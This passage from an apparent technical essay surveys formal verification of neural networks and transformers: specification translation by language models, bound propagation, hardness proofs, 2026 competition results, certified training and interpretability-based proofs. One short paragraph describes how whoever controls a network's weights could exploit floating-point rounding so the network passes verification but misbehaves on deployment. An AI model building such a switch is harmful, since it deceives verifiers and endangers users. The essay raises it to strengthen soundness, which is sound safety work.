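where *b* is the battery charge, *h* means "the drone is at base", G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A drone that makes three more deliveries and then flies home satisfies this formula. The operators probably meant something closer to

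G(*b* < 20 → (*r* U *h*)),

where *r* means "the drone is flying towards base" and U means "until". This excludes the extra deliveries. It may also exclude a detour around the school, depending on how someone defines *r*. The English sentence doesn't settle any of this.

Language models can now draft such translations. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) collects success rates from earlier work. One tool converted 71% of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch. Another produced specifications for 279 of 384 test programs, or 73%. A method for writing assertions about hardware was correct 89% of the time, and one for translating English into temporal logic reached 94.4%. The studies measured different things, so the rates can't be used to rank the tools. The figures are also second-hand, and some of the studies used models such as GPT-3.5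 and GPT-4o, so current systems probably do better.

Even the best of these rates is low for a safety case. If each translation has a 94.4% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that twenty requirements are all correct is about 32%. Beg and colleagues found that the models were more reliable on small, local statements than on full contracts for a piece of code. Contracts for Java programs often looked right to a reader but failed in the automated verifier. Those failures are fairly harmless because somebody sees them. Wrong translations that the tools accept are worse, such as the scheduling constraints that left out the days on which people were busy. In their own experiments, Beg and colleagues had someone with formal-methods expertise check every specification a model produced.

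Zheng and colleagues report that Vijay Ganesh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described another approach at the Shonan seminar. His group trains embeddings that place a formal statement close to informal statements with the same meaning and far from those with a different meaning. These embeddings help a language model find relevant examples as it translates. Using them to test whether a translation is correct would depend on the same assumption that safeNLP makes about S-BERT.

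The reviewer also has to be able to read the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues report that in VNN-LIB 1.0, the format neural network verifiers have used for years, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines for a single image dataset. The format also could not refer to two networks at once, so it could not express the requirement that a retrained network agree with its predecessor. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks.

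### Does a narrow enough task still need a foundation model?

A serious objection to the idea of a constrained domain is that anyone who can write down which command each request should produce has nearly written a program that does the job. The drone's 40 sentence patterns and 300 destinations need only a short parser, which an engineer could verify by ordinary methods. Misheard words don't weaken the objection much, because a program could compare the misheard request with all 12,000 valid ones and pick the closest.

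The language experiments offer some support for the objection. On the R-U-A-Robot data, Casadio and colleagues measured an F1 score of 93% for the small classifier and 55% for Vicuna with a suitable prompt. The F1 score combines the share of questions caught with the share of flags that were right. Vicuna dates from 2023, and a current chatbot would probably do far better, but the task clearly doesn't need one.

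A powerful model can be useful even in a completely formal domain, because a specification can define a correct answer without providing any way to find it. A theorem that fits on one line may need a proof of a hundred pages. The requirement that decompressing a file returns the original is very short, but it took AI agents a good deal of work to write a program that meets it. A route that must satisfy many constraints is also often easier to specify than to find.

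A designer can also constrain the outputs and leave the inputs free. An operator might say, "Take this to the place where my mother had her hip done." No parser could handle that, but the resulting command must still specify one of 300 points on the map. Even the small classifier benefits from broad training, since its 30 numerical inputs come from S-BERT.

The objection that a task precise enough to verify doesn't need a foundation model seems right about interpreting requests. If a domain is formal enough to prove that the model always understands the operator, a parser would usually do. The objection fails for tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A team that wants a proof and a reason to use a foundation model should therefore formalise the commands and operating conditions first, let people phrase requests as they like, and accept that the proof won't cover whether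 the model understood them.

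## How is a trained network verified, and what do transformers add?

To verify a network *f*, a tool has to prove that *f*(*x*) is in the allowed set *Y* for every input *x* in *X*. Most specifications in this field can be written as a limit on a single number. For a classifier that should give a particular label, the number is the margin, which is the score of that label minus the highest score among the others. The classifier gives that label throughout *X* if the margin is always positive there. Finding the smallest margin exactly usually takes a lot of computation, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. If it is negative, either some input breaks the property or the bound is too loose, and we can't determine which from the bound alone.

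### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The property to prove is *y* ≤ 2.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the inputs the two sums share: *x*₁ + *x*₂ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, while *x*₁ − *x*₂ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is −1.

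A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(*z*) ≤ *z*/2 + 1. Using this for both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The *x*₂ terms cancel, so the result is below 4. It is still above 2.5 because the line overestimates ReLU by as much as 1 in the middle of the range.

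To remove that error, the verifier splits the problem into cases. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative, the first ReLU returns 0, so *y* is at most 2 and this case is finished. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is zero or positive, the first ReLU returns its input unchanged, but relaxing the second still gives only *y* ≤ 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂. If that difference is zero or positive, *y* equals 2*x*₁, and if it is negative, *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, neither of which can exceed 2. Every input belongs to one of these three cases, so the property holds.

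The input (1, 0) gives *y* = 2, so the final bound is exact. If the property had been *y* ≤ 1.9, that input would have been a counterexample.

### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation extends the relaxation to networks of any depth. Suppose a neuron's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* below zero and *u* above it. Then

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

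for any slope α between 0 and 1. With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, the upper line is the *z*/2 + 1 of the example.

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs remain. It then maximises the function over the input box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the upper end of its range and the others to the lower end. The verifier also needs *l* and *u* for every neuron, so it first runs the same procedure on the earlier layers, treating each neuron there as the output.

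The slope α is free, and a better choice gives a tighter bound. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. According to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, it then combines these bounds with branch and bound, the systematic version of the splitting above. The verifier computes a bound for each open case, closes those the bound settles, and splits the rest. Each split also adds information about the inputs in that case, which the tool uses to tighten the next bounds.

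Only unstable neurons, those whose input can be negative or positive within *X*, need splitting. Each one can double the number of cases, so thirty allow up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Once every sign is fixed, the network is a linear function within that case, and a standard algorithm for linear problems finds the exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. In practice it may finish long before it has examined every combination of signs. The example needed only three cases instead of four.

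### Why some networks are hard for every known method

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced the solver *Reluplex* in 2017, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP-complete questions are the hardest of the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". No known algorithm answers all of them in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

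The proof builds networks that encode logic puzzles. A puzzle has variables that are true or false, and clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", all of which must hold. In a simplified version of the construction, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and for this clause it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)).

This is 0 when the clause is false and 1 when it is true. To rule out half-true variables, the network also subtracts *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each variable *x*. This term is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. With *m* clauses, the output reaches *m* only if some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. So a proof that the output always stays below *m* also proves that the puzzle has no solution, and a verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle quickly.

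The theorem describes the worst case, in which a network encodes a logic problem. A drone's network isn't trained to do that, and verifiers reach an answer for many trained networks. Still, the theorem implies that a method's success on one set of networks is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

### Transformers in theory

Theoretical results about transformers depend heavily on the assumptions made. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that what these models can compute depends critically on depth, width, numerical precision, input length and how the model encodes each token's position.

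*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return one answer, such as "accept" or "reject". It examines whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Verification problems contain this question. For example, proving that an encoder accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a value requires showing that no accepted message breaks the rule.

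| Assumptions about the encoder | Can a program always answer the question? |
|---|---|
| Texts of any length, exact arithmetic | No |
| Texts of any length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | No |
| A maximum length, with the problem's size counted in tokens | Yes, but the question is NP-complete |
| A maximum length, with the problem's size counted in the digits of that maximum | Yes, but the question is NEXPTIME-complete |
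| Texts of any length, a fixed number of bits per number | Yes, but the question is NEXPTIME-hard |

The two negative results hold for a specific encoder design. Its attention is "hard", meaning that each position averages over only the highest-scoring positions. Each token's embedding includes its position and the sum of all positions up to it, and a small ReLU network processes the scores. The proof works by translating a tiling puzzle that no program can solve in general into the question of whether such an encoder accepts some text. The results rule out any fully automatic method that is both sound and complete for all such encoders, but they don't rule out incomplete methods or a proof about one particular encoder.

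Real models use softmax, the exponential formula for attention weights, instead of hard attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports that Sälzer and others have since extended the undecidability result to softmax, for precision that is finite but has no fixed limit. The same paper proves that deciding whether two hard-attention transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. This matters for proving that a retrained model still agrees with its predecessor.

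A deployed model has a maximum context length and a fixed number of bits per number, so these undecidability results don't apply to it. In principle, a program could verify the model by running it on every possible text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ texts, far too many to test. The problems in the two NEXPTIME rows are also decidable but can be impractical to solve. Even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, for instance because a seven-digit length limit allows texts of a million tokens or more.

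### What attention adds

In an ordinary layer, the weights are constants, so a weighted sum of uncertain quantities is still a linear function of them. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Suppose one coordinate *q* of a query and one coordinate *k* of a key each lie between −1 and 1. Two planes lie above their product:

*qk* ≤ 1 + *q* − *k* and *qk* ≤ 1 − *q* + *k*.

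At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives this value, while the first gives 3. At *q* = −1 and *k* = 1, the product is again −1, but the first plane is exact and the second gives 3. A verifier that propagates a single plane therefore makes a large error somewhere, and the errors add up. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each attention score is a sum of 64 such products.

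The softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Take three keys with values 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is at most 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets an upper bound of 0 + 1/2 + 2/2 = 1.5 on the weighted sum. The sum can't reach this bound, because two weights of 1/2 would leave the first key with a weight of 0, and its weight is at least 1/5. The true maximum is 1.25, which occurs when the last key's score is at its upper limit and the other two are at their lower limits.

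Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that when the keys are sorted by value, the worst case always has the scores on one side of some threshold at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits. With *K* keys, the verifier therefore has to compare only *K* + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ. They also prove that no sound method can do better if it uses only a separate interval for each score.

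Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to the softmax. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the obstacle is instead the product of query and key. I think the mathematics supports Ataei, because the *Vertex-Softmax* result itself shows that the softmax is easy to handle once the score intervals are known.

 

Ataei proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head, one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side, is NP-hard with only two tokens, if both vary within boxes and one supplies the query. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. When the score can move by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no fast method can always approximate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range,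 unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

The problem becomes easy again if the query stays fixed, or if each word can change only to words on an explicit list. Ataei's algorithm then finds the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time, even though the number of combinations of listed words grows exponentially. This is encouraging for constrained domains, where someone could well write such lists. But the algorithm helps directly only in the first layer. After that, each position's vector mixes information from many words, so the vectors no longer vary independently.

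Layer normalisation is also hard to verify. It divides each token's vector by the spread of its coordinates, which depends on all of them together. A small perturbation can't push every coordinate to its limit at the same time, but a verifier that bounds each coordinate separately has to allow for that case. Ataei calculates that in GPT-2 small, where each vector has 768 coordinates, this approach overestimates one term of the spread by a factor of 767.

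Bounds also loosen with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates. Ataei measured this on parts of GPT-2 small by perturbing one token at a layer's input and subtracting the best linear approximation from the layer's response. CROWN, a standard form of linear bound propagation, typically overestimated the maximum of the remainder by a factor in the hundreds. Splitting is less effective here than for ReLU, because no finite number of cases makes the exponential linear.

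### Methods from 2020 to 2026

Most of this work builds on *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), in which Shi and colleagues derived linear bounds for each operation in a transformer and propagated them from input to output. They used the same one of the two planes for every product of a query and a key. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which represents sets of values as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so the verifier can detect when two quantities depend on the same input. In the hand-worked example, this would preserve the fact that *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ add up to 2*x*₁.

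Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve on the single plane. The smaller of two planes *A* and *B* is a tighter bound than either, but it has a crease, and propagating creases would multiply the number of cases. They rewrite it as

min(*A*, *B*) = *A* − ReLU(*A* − *B*)

and replace the ReLU with its lower line α(*A* − *B*). The result is (1 − α)*A* + α*B*, a flat plane between the two. Setting α to 0 recovers the 2020 method. One version of their tool chooses 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule, and a slower version tunes every α by gradient descent until the margin is positive or time runs out.

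Ataei instead bounds a whole attention head at once. His method treats the products of uncertain quantities as new variables and adds constraints that tie them together, so it can't combine the best attention weight and the best value for a token when no input produces both. As the perturbation shrinks, the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size.

| Work | Network | What may vary | Gain over earlier bounds | Time |
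|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentiment classifiers with 1 to 6 layers, and the 4-layer TinyBERT | The embedding of one word | With 6 layers, certified distances up to 3.6 times as large | 974 seconds instead of 11, for 6 layers on film reviews |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | A small attention model that tells a handwritten 0 from a 1 | Every pixel, by up to 0.03 | 77.8% of correctly classified images certified instead of 20.3% | Under 0.1 seconds in selected small tests |
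| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Every token the head reads, by up to 1% of its length | Typical error of 10% of the output's true range instead of 217% | 22 seconds instead of about 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues found that the methods differed little on networks with one layer but greatly on those with six, which fits the idea that small errors in each product accumulate. Their fast version took at most 1.7 times as long as the 2020 method and certified distances up to 1.8 times as large. However, these distances are in embedding space, and they acknowledge that the certified region may contain few meaningful words. Most of their models also leave out the division in layer normalisation, which removes one of the difficulties described above.

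The image results are much weaker on harder tasks. With all ten digits and the same pixel limit, the certified share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On pictures of clothing, with a complete transformer layer and a limit of 0.02, it rose from 5.6% to 14%. That model classified 71% of the pictures correctly.

Of the three sets of results, only Ataei's come from a trained language model, but they cover single attention heads in isolation. They still help interpret the other two. With an error of 217%, the older bound would make a stable head look fragile, so a failed proof may be due more to the verifier than to the model.

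### Why generating text is harder than classifying it

A classifier runs once, whereas a language model feeds each token it writes into its next run. Verification is still manageable if the specification requires one exact command and the model always picks the most probable token. The verifier can then assume at each step that the tokens so far are correct, and prove that the correct next token has the highest score. If this holds at every step, the whole command is correct. For a command of forty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the verifier has to prove about two million inequalities, but each has the same form as in classification.

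Verification gets much harder if the specification allows several commands. The drone may fly at any altitude below 100 metres, so the model might write "80" for one wording of a request and "90" for another. The verifier has to follow both, because the rest of the command may depend on which one the model wrote. With two possible tokens at each of forty steps, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, commands to consider. Loose bounds make this worse, because whenever the verifier can't prove that one token scores higher than another, it has to follow both, even if the model would never write one of them.

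The verifier could avoid branching by drawing a box around the embeddings of all possible next tokens. But the box would also include points that match no token. And because the newest token supplies the query for the next step, the query would vary together with the keys, which is the case that Ataei proved hard.

Output length also affects whether a transformer can be verified. Sälzer and colleagues studied only encoders because transformers that read one text and write another are so expressive that almost every verification question about them is undecidable. With no limit on length, such a model can use its output as memory and carry out any computation. A cap of forty tokens removes the undecidability for the drone, but a trillion commands are still possible.

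## How large a model can be verified today, and what could raise the limit?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for that network. The transformer image classifiers in the same competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the same tool neither proved nor disproved more than a third of their properties. There is therefore no single size below which networks are verifiable. The limit also depends on the set of inputs, the operations inside the network and how its developers trained it.

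### What the tools solved in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 3,373 problems. Most tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, the winner, settled 3,164 problems (94%), finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

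Many of the problems were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases, settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative than the total, so the table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of them.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers that may vary | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
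|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
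| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Stability of a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

### Why the parameter count misleads

VGG16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million. But when only one pixel may change, most of the network's values stay constant. Each filter in the first layer reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so one changed pixel affects that filter's output at only 9 of 50,176 positions. The change spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with very little to bound. When every pixel may change, the difficulty depends on how much each one may change, which the benchmark's description doesn't specify. VGG16 also uses only weighted sums, ReLUs and maximums, so it never multiplies two uncertain quantities as attention does.

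The lattice networks can be verified despite their size for a different reason. They have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. A verifier can cut the two-dimensional input square into small pieces and bound the network's output on each one, but this method quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows.

The vision transformers are much harder to verify relative to their size. They have two or three layers with three attention heads, and they classify colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. One cuts each image into 4 patches and the other into 16, so their sequences are very short compared with a language model's. Every pixel value may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The networks also use batch normalisation, whose scaling factors stay fixed after training, instead of layer normalisation. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved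 123 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. The networks are only about 60% and 62% accurate.

That success rate can't be compared directly with VGG16's. The transformer benchmark excluded images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so its 200 problems are the harder ones. VGG16's problems also had an average time limit of 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues verified a 4-layer TinyBERT, which is much larger than these vision transformers, but they let only one word's embedding vary.

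The smallest network in the table, with 275 parameters, shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on the property. It combines a controller, a network that imitates the motion of a simplified drone, and a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that should fall as the drone settles. The tool has to prove that this number falls throughout a ring-shaped region of states. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA List, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16 but none of the 68 provable ones for this network. The average time limit of only 27 seconds partly explains the failure, but the property also covers a whole region of states instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68.

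The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify because the function between their layers returns −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. Its output jumps at zero, so a straight line can't approximate it closely. No tool proved any property of these networks. α,β-CROWN had the best result, finding 36 counterexamples.

Difficulty can change even when the function stays the same. The ReluSplitter benchmark takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. For example, suppose a neuron's input *z* always lies between 1 and 3. Its ReLU returns *z* unchanged, so the verifier doesn't have to split it. The expression

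2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*)

also equals *z*, but it contains two ReLUs that may be on or off. PyRAT settled 94 of the 120 problems in this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them.

The verifier no longer limits results on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, each within 20 seconds, and 61% of the properties were false. Making more of the properties true would require a better classifier or better boxes, because a faster verifier would return the same answers.

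### How fast the limit moves

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's event. Seven tools took part in the final evaluation and the main track had 16 benchmarks, compared with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026. The largest network, VGG16, and the two vision transformers were the same in both years. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include the VGG16 and vision transformer benchmarks in the main track in 2025, while at least half did in 2026. This suggests that more teams now expect their tools to handle such networks.

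The competition isn't designed to measure progress over time. Its benchmarks, time limits and rules change, and Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for year-on-year tracking as a future idea. There has been some measured progress on individual problems. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers reported that a new method cut the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half. But in the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so halving the running time makes room for only one more unstable neuron. Real networks are usually easier to verify than the worst case, but faster search alone is unlikely to extend verification from 76,000 parameters to several billion.

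### Can the verdicts be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that a property holds usually comes with no evidence. Of the 3,164 answers that α,β-CROWN got credit for, 1,982 are claims that a property holds.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next-best tool proved 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose an unsound verifier. A program that always answered "proved" would have earned the same score. On another benchmark, 8 of the 72 properties were false, and ACT received penalties on 7 problems. ACT may be right about the transformers, but the competition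 results can't confirm it, so 123 is the safer figure.

Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, much like the construction Katz and colleagues used in their hardness proof. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on it. SoundnessBench contains properties with deliberately planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples among the benchmark's 60 problems and received its only main-track penalty there. Vibecheck found 39 and received no penalties. However, the α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, so the tool's high count is weaker evidence than it would be on another team's benchmark.

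Tools receive penalties for invalid or missing counterexamples as well as for false proofs. A late bug in how one tool wrote its counterexamples contributed to 955 penalties. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, received 94, 86 of them on safeNLP.

Rounding causes some of these disputes. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property, another could break a slightly relaxed version, and both could be judged correct. Under the 2026 rules, the counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported "proved" gets a penalty.

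If a tool's counterexample falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but no other tool gets a penalty. For example, if the property is that an output stays below 2 and a tool finds an input that produces 1.99995, that tool and one that reported "proved" each receive 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the standard software rounds its output.

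### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Most networks run in float32, a format that stores numbers with 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Under the format's rules, a machine can therefore get 0 for 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 if it works from left to right, or 1 if it does the subtraction first.

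*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such effects can fool verifiers that ignore rounding, as Szász and colleagues showed in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Someone who controls the weights could use a sum like the one above as a switch that makes a network behave well on the verifier's machine and badly on the customer's.

Rounding is less of a risk when the developer is honest, because a property proved with a large enough margin still holds after rounding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a standard bound on the rounding error. For a sum of *n* terms, the error is at most about *n* × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, plus any error already in the inputs. With 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 50, that is about 0.003. If the errors accumulated through all the layers stay below the margin that the verifier proved, the property also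 holds in float32. However, each layer can magnify the errors of the one before, so the bound grows with depth.

Some verifiers account for rounding as they compute, which slows them down. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU. It ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 but on one with a GPU in 2026, and the claim doesn't cover computations on the GPU.

A more general remedy is for the verifier to deliver a proof that a smaller program can check. For branch and bound, the proof would list the cases and give the inequalities that settle each one. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the output in one case is *y* = 2*x*₁. To show that *y* ≤ 2, the proof would supply the multiplier 2, because multiplying the known inequality *x*₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives the result. A checker would confirm this arithmetic with exact fractions and make sure that the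 cases cover every input, without needing to know how the verifier chose them.

Checkable proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because nobody would have to trust code that an AI agent wrote. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition. But a proof has to cover every case the verifier closed, so it may be enormous for a hard problem.

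### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can train the network so that simple bounds are good enough, instead of improving the verifier. In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 4 when the true maximum was 2. Certified training adjusts the weights to shrink such gaps. At each training step, it computes bounds on the network's outputs over a box of inputs and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label.

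Using only these bounds tends to make a network cautious and inaccurate, so one recent method, MTL-IBP, mixes two penalties:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on an attacked input + α × loss from interval bounds.

An attacked input is one that a search program has altered, within the box, to make the network fail. Raising α usually makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with this method for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proved that no allowed change alters the label.

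| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7-layer | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide 7-layer | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-layer | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide 7-layer | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7-layer | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide 7-layer | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

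Sorting the small colour images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes is much simpler than understanding a sentence, and ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of the images right. Classifiers protected against a change of 8/255, which people can barely see, get only 57% right, and the guarantee covers only about a third of the images.

The verifier can also distort the comparison, as in the first two rows. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but the verifier left 14.3% of its images unsettled. If the robustness property holds for all of those images, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network. The wide network could therefore be more robust, but the proofs take too long to confirm it. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training.

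Certified training has barely reached transformers. One of the two small vision transformers in the competition was trained with a loss from interval bounds, but with a weight of only 0.01. Casadio and colleagues trained their sentence classifiers on attacked points instead of computed bounds, which made more boxes provable but led to more false alarms. Certified training of a large language model would require computing bounds through dozens of layers of attention at every training step, and those bounds would probably be too loose to guide the training.

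### Using an explanation of the network in the proof

A verifier normally treats the weights as arbitrary numbers, but someone who knows how the network computes its answer may be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

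The networks had one layer, one attention head and roughly 8,000 parameters. The input was a short list of whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output was the largest of them. A computer can find the exact accuracy on lists of four numbers by testing all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possibilities, but there are about 10³⁶ possible lists of 20 numbers, which is too many to test.

The networks learned to pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attended to. An idealised version shows how this helps. Suppose the attention score of a number *t* is exactly 5*t*. If the largest number appears once, every other score is at least 5 lower, so with four numbers the weight on the largest is at least

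1/(1 + 3*e*⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98.

If the largest number appears more than once, its copies have an even higher combined weight. This one inequality covers all 16.8 million lists, so the proof is complete if copying with a weight of 0.98 always produces the right answer.

A trained network only approximates this pattern. Its scores don't rise by exactly the same amount at each step, and the matrices that do the copying contain small errors with no apparent regularity. A proof has to either check these errors in detail, which makes it long, or assume they combine in the worst possible way, which makes the guarantee weak. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds on accuracy, while a more faithful explanation of the network gave tighter ones. The researchers identify the accumulation of these errors as a key obstacle.

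This obstacle looks serious for larger models. In a network with one layer, the errors enter the answer almost directly, but in a network with dozens of layers, each error passes through all the later layers. The task was also unusually convenient, because the algorithm is simple and everyone agrees on the right answer. The approach is still attractive because it is the only one in this section that could, in principle, make the length of a proof depend on the complexity of the learned algorithm rather than the number of weights that implement it.

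### Replacing the network with an automaton

Another possibility is to convert the network into something that already has good verification methods. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose this for language models. A weighted automaton has a fixed number *r* of states and reads a text one token at a time. Each token σ has an *r* × *r* matrix *M*σ, and the automaton gives the text σ₁…σₙ the weight

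ν *M*σ₁ *M*σ₂ ⋯ *M*σₙ τ,

where ν and τ are a starting and a finishing vector. If the weights are probabilities, many questions become matrix algebra. To find the probability that a text contains no forbidden token, one adds up the matrices of the allowed tokens to get *M* and computes ν(*I* − *M*)⁻¹τ, provided that the sum over all lengths converges. This one calculation covers texts of every length.

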